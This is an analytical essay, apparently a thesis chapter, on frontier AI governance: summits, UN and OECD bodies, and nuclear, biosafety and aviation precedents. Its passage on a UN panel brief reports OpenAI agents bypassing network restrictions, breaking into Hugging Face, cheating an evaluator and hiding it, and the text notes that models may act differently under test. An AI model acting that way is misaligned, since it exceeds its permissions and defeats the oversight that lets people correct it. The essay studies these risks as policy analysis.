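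| May 2024 | Seoul commitments by 16 companies | Companies set risk thresholds and consider outside evaluations |
| September 2026 | Appeal led by Finland and Norway | Leaders call for mandatory testing and evaluators' access |

This sequence is good evidence that a proposal by campaigners can enter official language quickly. It is weaker evidence that the campaigners caused the change, because OpenAI had already let outside researchers test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. The campaigners may have turned an occasional practice into something people expect of every developer, which would still be norm entrepreneurship.

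A developer's home government can also cut off outside testers, regardless of the texts' wording. CNA reports that on 11 October 2026 the Trump administration lifted a block on American laboratories giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to models. The British testers had expertise and an official mandate, but their access still depended on the US government.

### Four platforms for the same campaign

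Campaigners had many forums to choose from. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describe AI governance as a "regime complex", a set of overlapping arrangements with no central institution. They cite a Council of Europe inventory that counts 166 AI governance initiatives launched by international organizations between 2015 and 2021, slightly more than by national authorities. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, cites another survey that found 47 proposals for international AI institutions. A group that fails in one forum can take its idea to another, but governments can also switch forums to seek weaker rules.

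Four platforms have mattered most for frontier AI.

| Platform | Who controls the agenda | Permanent staff | Can it monitor anyone? | Effect on the norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | The host government | None; each host assembles a team | No | Emphasis changes with each host |
| International AI Safety Report | The chair and expert writers, within a remit from governments | A secretariat in Britain's AI Security Institute, but no separate organization | No; it reviews published evidence | Demands become findings and open questions |
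| G7 Hiroshima Process and OECD reporting | G7 governments; the OECD runs the reporting | Yes, at the OECD | Partly; it publishes companies' own answers | Testing becomes something to disclose |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Panel members for the science; member states for the Dialogue | Yes, at the UN | No | Safety joins access, rights and development |

The hosts of the AI summits have chosen both the guests and the subject. Velasco and colleagues found that each summit's focus largely followed the host's national priorities. Britain invited 28 participants and concentrated on safety, whereas France expected more than 90 countries and added tracks on the future of work and on culture. The campaign for frontier AI norms benefited when the host agreed with it but suffered when the next host had other priorities.

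A summit's emphasis can change even under one host. BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host* reports that in February 2026 the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, said the Geneva summit would focus on AI and international law. NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026) reports that by July his colleague Albert Rösti had presented two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity, and its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. The two plans are compatible, but a campaigner who had prepared a proposal on binding rules in February might have found less room for it on the agenda in July.

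Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at Bletchley and chose Bengio to chair it. An interim edition appeared for Seoul in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. Participating governments nominate an advisory panel, but the writers decide what the report contains. It summarizes research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and on how well safeguards work, but does not recommend policies. Officials can therefore use the report to justify testing, but it doesn't commit anyone to test.

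G7 leaders began the Hiroshima Process at their summit in Japan in May 2023, and the code of conduct that followed covers red teaming, labels for AI-made content and reports on what a model can and cannot do. In February 2025 the OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies, opened a reporting framework in which companies voluntarily answer questions about how they follow the code. The OECD publishes the answers but does not inspect the companies. Because the OECD's main strength is comparing practices across countries, its involvement made it easier to compare how companies follow the norm. It also made the norm easier to satisfy, since a company that uses no outside testers can explain why and still file a report.

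**The UN panel and Global Dialogue.** The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. The panel informs the Global Dialogue, an annual discussion open to all UN members. El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the Dialogue in its first year. The panel's mandate excludes military AI, though Guterres called it "intentionally broad" at the panel's first meeting (United Nations, *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). Its preliminary report of July 2026 covers seven areas, including farming, jobs, human rights, culture and child safety (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026).

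The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* reports the panel's finding that most countries, even advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. It also reports that the United States has 75% of the computing power among the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%. Independent testing by a few rich countries may satisfy a campaigner whose main concern is dangerous models, but most UN members would still have to rely on someone else's assessments. The September appeal addressed this problem by calling for access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation in every region.

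Natorski argues that states remain the decisive actors in these forums, even where companies and campaigners have seats. This is accurate for the summits and the G7, where governments negotiate the text, but less accurate for the scientific bodies, where governments help choose the experts but do not edit their findings. The drawback of this independence is that no government has to act on what the experts write.

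### Did the platform shape the treatment of catastrophic risk?

If a platform's purposes shape the norm, as Finnemore and Sikkink claim, diplomatic and scientific texts should treat catastrophic risk differently. The two kinds of text were close at Bletchley, where governments warned of catastrophic harm, though Natorski points out that they balanced the warning with praise for AI's enormous opportunities. In the Seoul declaration, governments committed to guarding against "the full spectrum" of risks and gave innovation and inclusivity as much prominence as safety. In Paris, they signed a declaration about sustainable and inclusive AI.

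The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* was published as evidence for the Paris summit, less than two weeks before it began. The report still covered biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It recorded that some experts thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it improbable but serious enough to deserve attention. Experts were therefore still writing about the subject when governments dropped it. France wanted a broader meeting, and the United States had just changed administration, so the host's aims and a great power's politics may both explain the difference.

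A better test keeps the campaigner the same. On 21 September 2026 the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, co-chaired by Bengio, published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. It covers an incident in which OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the brief, between May and July the agents bypassed network restrictions, communicated across test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. No human directed the individual steps.

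The experts defined loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. In their view, three conditions had coincided: a goal that conflicted with human intentions, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. They declined to estimate how likely a severe loss of control was or when it might occur, and they presented practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options rather than recommendations. Three weeks later, Bengio signed the October letter demanding air-gapping and compulsory reporting in response to the same incident and others like it.

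Bengio probably did not change his mind in three weeks. The panel had to speak for 40 experts under a mandate to be "non-prescriptive", whereas people who disagreed with the letter could decline to sign it. This is strong evidence that the platform affects what a campaigner asks for, but it does not prove that it changes what he believes.

Campaigners can also shape the platform. Bengio and his co-chair Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, had both signed the red lines appeal before the General Assembly appointed them. The brief declines to give probabilities, but the panel's press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), is more dramatic and includes a warning that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". The brief came out on the same day as the appeal by Finland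 and Norway, and Guterres welcomed both in one message.

Critics think this influence distorted the science. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) ask why the panel chose this incident first and why it treated the breach mainly as a failure of the model. They argue that the result was predictable because OpenAI built a system with a fixed goal, few legitimate ways to reach it and weak rules. They also object to calling the agents' behaviour a willing "sacrifice", because text from such systems is not evidence of human motives. They would rather hold companies legally liable, which does not require settling whether AI might cause a catastrophe.

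The disagreement affects who has to change. If the problem is how models acquire goals, the remedy is new research and training methods, which developers are best placed to supply, but if it is corporate negligence, courts can act now. Tucker and colleagues somewhat overstate the contrast, since the panel did say the immediate lesson was neglect of basic cybersecurity, and it discussed liability, along with the difficulty of proving causation and defining reasonable care. But their objection shows that a panel can be formally neutral on policy and still favour one solution through the case and vocabulary it chooses.

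### Should the summits have a permanent secretariat?

The AI summits have never had a secretariat, a standing office that organizes meetings, keeps records and follows up on decisions. International meetings usually grow out of an existing organization, as the annual climate conferences do, but the AI summits began without one.

The main argument for a secretariat is that promises now last longer than the team that obtained them. At the Seoul summit, companies agreed to present their safety frameworks in Paris, but by then the host had changed and no office had the ongoing job of checking the results. Velasco and colleagues argue that a standing staff could track commitments between summits and relieve poorer hosts of some administrative work. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections and Recommendations* also recommends that organizers evaluate progress on past commitments and explain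 how they will choose future hosts. In a July 2026 update, Velasco and colleagues conclude that informal structures, host-driven agendas and an ad hoc secretariat still limit the summit series' long-term impact.

One argument against a standing secretariat is that governments might become less willing to host summits. A president who can set the agenda has more reason to spend money on a summit and telephone other leaders. If a standing office were in charge, hosting might become a logistical chore. Each possible host organization for the secretariat also has a drawback. China does not belong to the OECD, for instance, so it might distrust an office there. Negotiations over money and membership could take years while the technology kept changing. The UN already has a staff, a panel and an annual dialogue, so a second bureaucracy might duplicate their work.

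Velasco and colleagues proposed a compromise in January 2025. A small core team would stay in place across several summits, and past, present and future hosts would work together, but each host would have the final say over its own summit's results. A group of leading AI countries would control the agenda on advanced AI, and the leading companies would take part, perhaps as observers. Some of the proposal's many authors work for Google DeepMind or the Future of Life Institute, which have a direct interest in who takes part.

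Switzerland has so far strengthened its own summit rather than the series. It appointed Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to help shape the Geneva meeting, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027*. She has long experience running an international scientific institution, but her appointment is for one summit. The Swiss organizers do want continuity, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship*.

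The strongest argument is for a small team whose only job is to keep a public list of what each government and company has promised and to report before every summit on what each has done. That would address the summ和 series' clearest weakness while leaving hosts in control of the agenda. It would not give anyone access to a company's models, and it could not have persuaded the United States to sign in Paris.

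## Do nuclear, biosecurity and aviation precedents transfer to frontier AI?

A summit secretariat could keep a list of promises but not inspect laboratories. People who want a stronger institution usually point to one that already oversees another dangerous technology. Most often they choose the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether countries are diverting nuclear material to weapons. Others draw on the safety rules for biological laboratories or aircraft. Parts of all three models transfer to AI, but the nuclear inspections that politicians mention most are among the hardest to copy.

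### How grafting works

Richard Price's *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998), a study of the campaign against land mines, shows how grafting, the linking of a new norm to an accepted one, works. The laws of war already prohibited attacks that fail to distinguish soldiers from civilians. A mine explodes under whoever steps on it, often years after the war ends, so campaigners could argue that mines broke a rule governments had already accepted rather than seek support for a new one. For Price, grafting involves both inheritance and calculation, because campaigners cannot invent the older rule but can choose which one to use.

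The graft also shifted the burden of proof from critics of mines to the governments that kept them, which now had to show why they needed them. A 1996 Red Cross study made this harder because it found little evidence that mines had decided the outcome of wars.

The argument about mines rested on the easily checked fact that a mine explodes whether a soldier or a child steps on it. Grafting an existing norm onto AI also needs a factual basis. Frontier models must resemble plutonium, a virus or an airliner in whatever respect made the original rule work.

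### What campaigners can borrow

Campaigners can borrow a moral category that makes some conduct shameful whatever its benefits, a technical practice such as counting nuclear material, or an institutional design such as an agency with its own inspectors. Any of these can transfer without the others. For example, a government might come to see releasing a dangerous model as shameful but still have no way to find out whether anyone has done it.

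The nuclear taboo is the best-known moral category available. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, argues that the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, helped to stigmatize governments that consider operating outside it. He thinks a similar treaty could stigmatize especially dangerous kinds of AI. It would be harder to negotiate, he thinks, because AI affects all of society, unlike nuclear weapons, which belong to the military, and governments would first have to agree on which dangers to condemn. He suggests starting with narrow military matters such as autonomous weapons. This is sensible because a taboo works best on something that respectable people can avoid altogether, and hundreds of millions of people use AI for ordinary work.

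Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz accepts that the two technologies differ greatly but argues that the analogy is still useful because it helps researchers borrow concepts such as deterrence, learn which policies failed and discuss ambitious proposals. The sample probably favours the analogy, since Hatz searched for works that set out to draw such lessons and excluded those that did not engage enough with a nuclear case. The argument is also stronger for using the analogy in research than for modelling AI institutions on nuclear ones. Diplomats can learn from a failed 1946 plan even if AI has little in common with uranium, but an inspection regime for AI would require something that inspectors can check.

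Four conditions help us judge whether a practice or institution would transfer to AI: an observable object to control, agreement on what counts as failure, operators with a commercial interest in safety, and a regulator with access. The nuclear, biosecurity and aviation regimes vary in how well they meet these conditions even in their own fields.

| Test | Nuclear safeguards | Laboratory biosafety | Civil aviation |
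|---|---|---|---|
| Observable object | Uranium and plutonium, which inspectors can measure | Microbes, which are invisible and multiply | Aircraft, crews and flight records |
| Agreement on failure | Strong: missing or diverted material | Strong on infections and escapes, weaker on which experiments are too risky | Strong: a crash |
| Commercial interest in safety | Moderate | Often weak, because much of the work is public research | Strong, because passengers avoid unsafe airlines |
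| Regulator with access | Yes, while the government cooperates | Varies by country and funder | Yes, through national regulators |

### The proposal for an IAEA for AI

In May 2023, Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed an international authority like the IAEA to inspect AI projects above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits and restrict deployment. According to an article from CIRSD, a Belgrade think tank, the AI ethics experts Rumman Chowdhury and Gary Marcus also supported the idea. That June, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he favoured it but that only member states could create such an agency.

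Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a sequence of steps. National AI safety institutes would first test frontier models and build up their network. Governments would then use the AI summits to agree on safeguards, monitor compliance and eventually trial data centre inspections. A separate agreement would stop countries without a certified regulatory system from importing the most advanced chips.

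Events in 2026 added an argument for the proposal. In June, the Trump administration's restrictions took Anthropic's newest models offline. The administration then allowed about a hundred American institutions to use the most capable one. In *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, Accascina (2026) objects that one government made both decisions about a technology that affects everyone. He wants the UN to have technical staff who can examine the work of frontier laboratories and asks why only two countries should have the assurance that government testing provides.

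The appeal that Finland and Norway launched that September left the form of any new institution open. In a Politico interview summarized by the Greek outlet Enikos, Finnish president Alexander Stubb said that he and Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre would personally prefer a new organization within the UN, similar to the IAEA. But he did not want anyone to reject the idea just because it involved the UN, a remark that Enikos takes as a reference to Donald Trump.

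Støre made the same comparison, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). But the Romanian outlet DCNews reports that he also hoped the G7 and the G20 would take up the issue, because they are more focused than the UN. The choice between the two matters because only the G20 includes China.

Two weeks later, Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy told Lenta.ru that an AI counterpart to the IAEA was unlikely because the technology's spread was hard to control. In Barbados on 23 November, Guterres nevertheless asked governments to establish a framework with independent oversight by the following year, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

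### How inspectors account for nuclear material

IAEA safeguards resemble a financial audit. Operators keep records of their nuclear material, and inspectors compare these with what they find. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes supporting measures, including seals, cameras, and routine and special inspections. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) explains that the IAEA also uses satellite images and takes environmental samples, which can reveal traces of undeclared work.

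The central calculation gives the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

Here PB is the stock at the start of the period, X is what arrived, Y is what left, and PE is the stock measured at the end. If a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg, it should have 110 kg. If inspectors measure 109 kg, 1 kg is unaccounted for, and they have to decide whether measurement error could explain the difference.

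The IAEA uses 8 kg of plutonium as its "significant quantity", the approximate amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb. The loss of that much is hard to detect at a large plant. A plant that handled 8,000 kg a year and measured it with an error of 1% could be wrong by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore rely on cameras and seals as well as measurements and accounts.

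### Can computing power play the same part?

Most detailed proposals would count advanced chips instead of plutonium. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that both have civilian and military uses, require large investments and come from a concentrated supply chain. Belfield argues that the chip supply chain is more concentrated. Each good controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Chips are also separate objects that could carry serial numbers, so inspectors could count them without the measurement errors of a plutonium plant.

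A register of chips would show who could train a frontier model. To find out who had done so, inspectors would also need to know how the chips were used. The computing that goes into a training run is roughly

C = N × p × u × t,

where N is the number of chips, p is the peak speed of each, u is the fraction of that speed achieved in practice and t is the running time. In 2023, the Biden administration required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, a rule that Trump later revoked. With chips that have a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieve 40% of it, a run of that size takes about 32,000 chips and 90 days. It would be difficult to hide a data centre that large.

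Belfield describes one possible check on how companies use their chips. An auditor would send cryptographic challenges to randomly selected chips. A chip that did not respond in time might be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use but nothing about the content of the work, which would protect trade secrets.

The main technical objection is that the computing needed for a given AI capability falls every year, unlike the plutonium needed for a bomb. If better methods halved it annually, the 32,000 chips in the example would become 4,000 after three years. Regulators could lower the threshold, but they would then have to monitor many more data centres. Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would be much less attractive if algorithms improved significantly or if companies could distribute training across many sites.

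Finished models are even harder to track. Anyone who obtains a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can copy them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that fissile material cannot be copied this way. Chips are also not radioactive, so radiation detectors at borders cannot find smuggled ones.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) makes the more fundamental objection that inspectors can count centrifuges without being as capable as the people they inspect, but checking an AI system's capabilities requires an inspector as capable as the system. This seems too strong for finding dangers, because government testers have found flaws in models they could not have built. It is more convincing for showing that a danger is absent, because an AI system, unlike uranium, may behave differently when it is being tested. According to the UN's scientific panel,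 the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face also cheated an evaluator.

Some nuclear specialists think such problems are a reason to get involved. The European Leadership Network's *From nuclear stability to AI safety* accepts that AI lacks state control and reliable verification tools, but argues that experts should adapt nuclear-era tools. Mauricio Baker, whose study of arms control Hatz discusses, thinks verification could become manageable if governments focused on chips and prepared the methods early. He may be right about chips, but verifying a limit on computing would not show whether a model below the limit was safe.

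### Would the inspectors get in?

The IAEA's recent experience in Iran shows how much its work depends on access. Its director, Rafael Grossi, told RIA Novosti in July 2026 that inspectors had known the location and amount of Iran's nuclear material until the war of June 2025. Afterwards they had to watch the damaged sites by satellite. *AIEA estima que capacidade de energia nuclear pode mais que triplicar* (2026) reports that he said in September that the agency had done no field verification in Iran for more than six months, apart from one inspection at the Bushehr power plant.

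*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) points to other weaknesses. The discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991 depended partly on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. North Korea faced limited consequences when it left the NPT in 2003. States with a veto in the UN Security Council can protect themselves and their allies from sanctions.

An AI agency would face the veto problem immediately because it would have to inspect the United States and China, which already have the most capable models. The IAEA mostly inspects countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The NPT requires those countries to accept comprehensive safeguards, but the five recognized nuclear powers, including the United States and China, allow inspections only at civilian sites they choose to offer.

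A closer precedent is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which American and Soviet officials inspected each other's missile sites from 1988. Each side accepted inspections because it wanted to inspect the other, and the treaty ended when the United States withdrew in 2019. Finland could propose a similar arrangement for AI, but the United States and China would have to want it.

The NPT also rewarded states that gave up weapons with access to peaceful nuclear technology. Belfield's equivalent is access to chips, but *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that export controls belong to states, not to the IAEA. An AI agency would therefore depend largely on the United States to reward compliance, and China might see the arrangement as a way to preserve an American lead. Hatz cites a study by Boudreaux and colleagues that draws this lesson from the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American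 proposal for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to secure American dominance.

The IAEA analogy is ambiguous because the agency has two jobs. Its safeguards are meant to detect deliberate diversion of nuclear material, and its safety work is meant to prevent accidents like Chernobyl. On safety, it publishes standards and sends experts to countries that invite them, but it cannot order a government to shut down a reactor. An AI agent that escapes from a test is more like a reactor accident than a theft of plutonium, so an exact copy of the IAEA could advise on that risk but would have no power to stop anyone.

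National nuclear regulators are a stricter model because they can refuse a licence until an operator shows that a plant is acceptably safe. Some of the researchers in Hatz's review want AI developers to meet a similar standard. Nuclear operators also have a commercial reason to police one another, since an accident at one plant could threaten the whole industry. This is partly why American power companies created their own inspection body after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. AI companies may develop the same fear, but they also compete to release models first, a pressure that power companies with local monopolies did not face.

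### From biosafety levels to AI Safety Levels

Biosecurity is a closer precedent for frontier AI than nuclear security in one respect, because a single stolen microbe sample or copy of model weights can be used to make more. Laboratories rely more on containing microbes than on counting them.

The American government's biosafety manual, first published in 1984, sets out four levels. At level 1, students can handle harmless bacteria on an open bench. Level 2 adds protection for work with moderately dangerous microbes such as *Salmonella*. Level 3 covers microbes that can cause serious disease through the air, such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and requires controlled airflow. At level 4, for viruses such as Ebola, staff work in sealed cabinets or in suits with their own air supply.

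Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels on this scheme in September 2023. Level 1 was for systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. Level 2 was for models that showed early signs of dangerous capabilities but gave little practical help beyond what a search engine could provide. Level 3 was for models that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed some ability to act autonomously. It required stronger security and safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic applied Level 3 protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons.

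Anthropic borrowed biosafety's technical practice of deciding in advance which precautions each degree of danger requires. But biologists usually know which microbe they are handling before they choose a laboratory, whereas Belfield notes that people often learn what an AI system can do only after its training, or even after its release. Anthropic's levels also apply to commercial products, so the company can't simply contain a model as a laboratory contains a microbe. It has to let customers use the model while preventing them from misusing it.

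The biggest difference is who makes the decisions. Public agencies write the biosafety manual, and publicly funded institutions must answer to their funders. Anthropic wrote its own levels, ran most of the tests and decided which level applied. The best defense of this arrangement is that nobody else was ready to do this in 2023, and that a company's written thresholds at least give outsiders a standard to hold it to.

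Containment can fail even when the rules are clear. After the main SARS epidemic ended in 2003, the virus infected laboratory workers in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing. Biologists also disagree about which experiments are worth the risk. In 2011, two research teams made a deadly bird flu virus more transmissible between ferrets, and the dispute over whether anyone should do such work lasted for years. Efforts to get AI developers to agree on a danger threshold will probably lead to similar arguments.

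The air-gapping that AI scientists demanded in October 2026 is a simpler form of containment than an AI Safety Level and easier to inspect. But developers have a commercial incentive to build agents that can use the internet, which air-gapping would prevent.

### What Asilomar settled

The biologists' best-known act of restraint came before the four levels. In 1974, a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers generally complied. In February 1975, about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to replace the pause with precautions graded by risk. They recommended physical containment and the use of weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. They thought a few experiments were too dangerous to do yet.

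The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, turned these recommendations into guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them as experience suggested that the original fears were exaggerated. Asilomar therefore settled how most of the work could resume and established that scientists could adjust the rules as they gathered evidence.

The organizers of the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. The public had little say, and in 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily halted some recombinant DNA research at local universities while citizens reviewed it. The federal guidelines that followed the conference bound researchers who took public money but not private companies, just as the first biotechnology firms were starting.

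The Future of Life Institute drew on Asilomar's prestige in 2017 by holding an AI conference there, which produced 23 principles. Its 2023 open letter cited those principles but failed to secure a pause in frontier AI training. The 1974 request to pause some recombinant DNA research came from leaders in the field, and most of the researchers depended on public grants and had no products to sell. By 2023, frontier AI developers had investors, customers and rivals. Asilomar is therefore only weak evidence that companies will restrain themselves once an industry exists, although it is good evidence that scientists can do so beforehand.

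The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons has no inspectors, and the United States rejected a draft inspection system in 2001. It argued that inspections would not catch cheats and would put commercial secrets at risk. Both are plausible objections to inspecting AI laboratories.

### What aviation does

Aviation is an appealing precedent because flying became very safe while remaining a competitive business. Before a new type of airliner can carry passengers, its manufacturer must use analysis and tests to show a regulator that the design meets detailed standards. The usual limit for a failure that would destroy the aircraft is about one per billion flight hours.

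When an aircraft crashes, independent investigators examine the wreckage and flight recorders. Under international rules, the purpose of the investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board can criticize the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, but cannot make rules itself.

Airlines also learn from mistakes that do not cause crashes. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same error on the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing, but the warning had not reached TWA's pilots. The FAA then funded a confidential reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes names from the reports, and pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty.

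Since 1999, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, has audited whether governments have the laws, inspectors and procedures to oversee their airlines. It does not ground airlines or certify aircraft, but other countries can act on its findings. In 2015, ICAO reported a serious safety concern about Thailand's oversight, and Japan and South Korea then stopped Thai airlines from adding flights.

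Most of these practices have a partial counterpart in AI.

| Aviation practice | Closest AI counterpart | What the AI version lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Certification before use | The September 2026 appeal for mandatory testing before deployment | An authority that can refuse permission |
| Independent accident investigation | The UN panel's brief on the Hugging Face incident | Power to demand records and interview staff |
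| Confidential incident reporting | California's 2025 law requiring frontier developers to report critical safety incidents | A neutral body that shares lessons and protects people who report honest mistakes |
| ICAO audits of governments | A 2023 proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues to certify countries' AI regulation | Governments willing to create it |

Certification is the hardest of these to transfer. Engineers can calculate the load that will break a wing, but nobody can calculate how often a general-purpose model will fail when people use it in millions of different ways. Aviation regulators have the same difficulty with machine learning in aircraft, because they normally ask engineers to trace software back to written requirements, and a trained neural network cannot readily be traced this way. Supporters of certification can reply that regulators could certify a model for particular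 uses, or require tests for a few severe dangers. This would be useful, but it would cover only those uses or dangers, whereas an airworthiness certificate covers whether the whole aircraft is safe to fly.

Commercial incentives for safety are also weaker in AI than in aviation. Passengers can refuse to fly with an unsafe airline, but the victims of an AI-assisted biological attack might never have used the model. Hatz describes research by Stafford and colleagues suggesting that investing in safety can increase risk if it encourages companies to deploy immature systems faster.

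Even in aviation, a commercial interest in safety is not enough to prevent disasters. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees and did not fully understand the flight-control software involved. AI regulators could easily become even more dependent on the companies they oversee, since frontier developers employ many of the people who understand the models best.

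Incident reporting looks like the most promising practice to transfer to frontier AI. People can support it without agreeing about human extinction, because someone who blames a containment failure on poor engineering has as much reason to want a report as someone who fears a loss of control. Hatz cites a recommendation by Ortega that developers decide in advance which events they must report. The main obstacle is the small number of companies. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous among many thousands, but if only five developers could have had an incident, readers may guess which one did. A neutral body might have to share the technical lesson and omit most details of the incident.

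### Which model fits Stubb's institution?

Tasavallan presidentti's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) quotes Stubb as calling for international bodies to set standards, monitor their verification and convene states when AI passes certain capability thresholds. That fits ICAO at least as well as the IAEA, despite his stated preference for the IAEA. ICAO sets standards and checks how governments enforce them, but leaves inspections of airlines to national regulators. An AI body on this model could audit the work of American and British testers without sending its own inspectors into OpenAI.

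ICAO-style audits would require less of the United States and China than nuclear-style inspections, which makes them more realistic. Trager and colleagues based their proposal partly on ICAO for this reason, and suggested that countries could refuse trade in AI products from places that failed certification. But airlines need permission to land in other countries, so a bad audit can hurt a country's airlines. In AI, middle powers depend on American models, as the American restrictions of June 2026 showed. A middle power that rejected those models would mainly hurt itself, unless a market as large as the European Union did the same.

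An auditor also needs a standard to audit against. Hindustan Times notes that the September appeal doesn't define the capability thresholds that would bring governments together. The White House Accord is voluntary, so an ICAO for AI would find few binding US federal rules on frontier models whose enforcement it could check.

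## Has any frontier AI norm reached a tipping point?

No norm that would constrain a frontier developer has reached a tipping point. Ninety states endorsed the New Delhi declaration, more than the third of UN members that Finnemore and Sikkink suggest as the minimum for a tipping point, but the declaration does not commit them to testing any models. Only ten states and the European Union have backed the most specific summit statement on testing.

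### Which norm to count

The summit texts contain at least three different standards, although people often speak of a single norm of AI safety. A count of signatories therefore means little until we know which standard they accepted.

**AI should be safe.** In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI by consensus, so on paper every UN member accepts this norm. That doesn't show that the norm tipped, because a tipping point is only meaningful when a norm has to overcome resistance, and no government had ever argued for unsafe AI.

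**AI should stay under human control.** This norm is more demanding, because an AI agent's usefulness often comes from working without supervision. But a government can accept the principle and mean anything from an off switch to a person approving every important action.

**Frontier models should be independently tested before release.** This standard specifies which models need testing, who should test them (someone other than the developer) and when, so an outsider could tell whether a company had broken it. It is also the easiest of the three to dilute, because a government can drop "independently" or "before release" and still claim to support testing.

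### What governments endorsed

The table counts the states on each summit text's own list. The European Union endorsed all six texts but is not in the count.

| Text | States | Share of 193 UN members | Furthest wording on testing frontier models | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 | 15% | Developers are responsible for safety testing | Yes | Yes |
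| Bletchley leaders' statement, November 2023 | 10 | 5% | Governments have a role in seeing that outside evaluations happen, before and after release | Yes | No |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | 10 | 5% | No testing standard; support for safety institutes | Yes | No |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | 27 | 14% | Governments have a role in promoting outside evaluations | Yes | No |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 56 | 29% | None | No | Yes |
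| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 90 | 47% | None | Yes | Yes |

The Bletchley figure comes from the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which lists only one country that joined later, New Zealand in October 2024. If Bletchley had started a cascade, more countries should have asked to sign, although Britain may not have invited them to.

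The published signatory counts for Paris don't show that it reached the threshold of a third of UN members. Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) reproduces a numbered list of 58 countries, but it includes Estonia twice and the Vatican, which is not a UN member, so the list contains 56 member states. Other published lists differ by a few names. HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives a total of 64 signatories, equal to about a third of UN membership, but that total includes bodies such as the African Union Commission.

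Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that 88 countries and international organizations had endorsed the declaration when it was released. The list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has since grown to 90 countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund. It includes Russia, Iran and Cuba, but not Pakistan, South Africa, or Nigeria and Türkiye, which had both signed at Bletchley.

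Only New Delhi clearly passes 64. Bletchley could not have, because only 28 countries attended. A small number of signatures can therefore reflect a small meeting rather than a lack of support.

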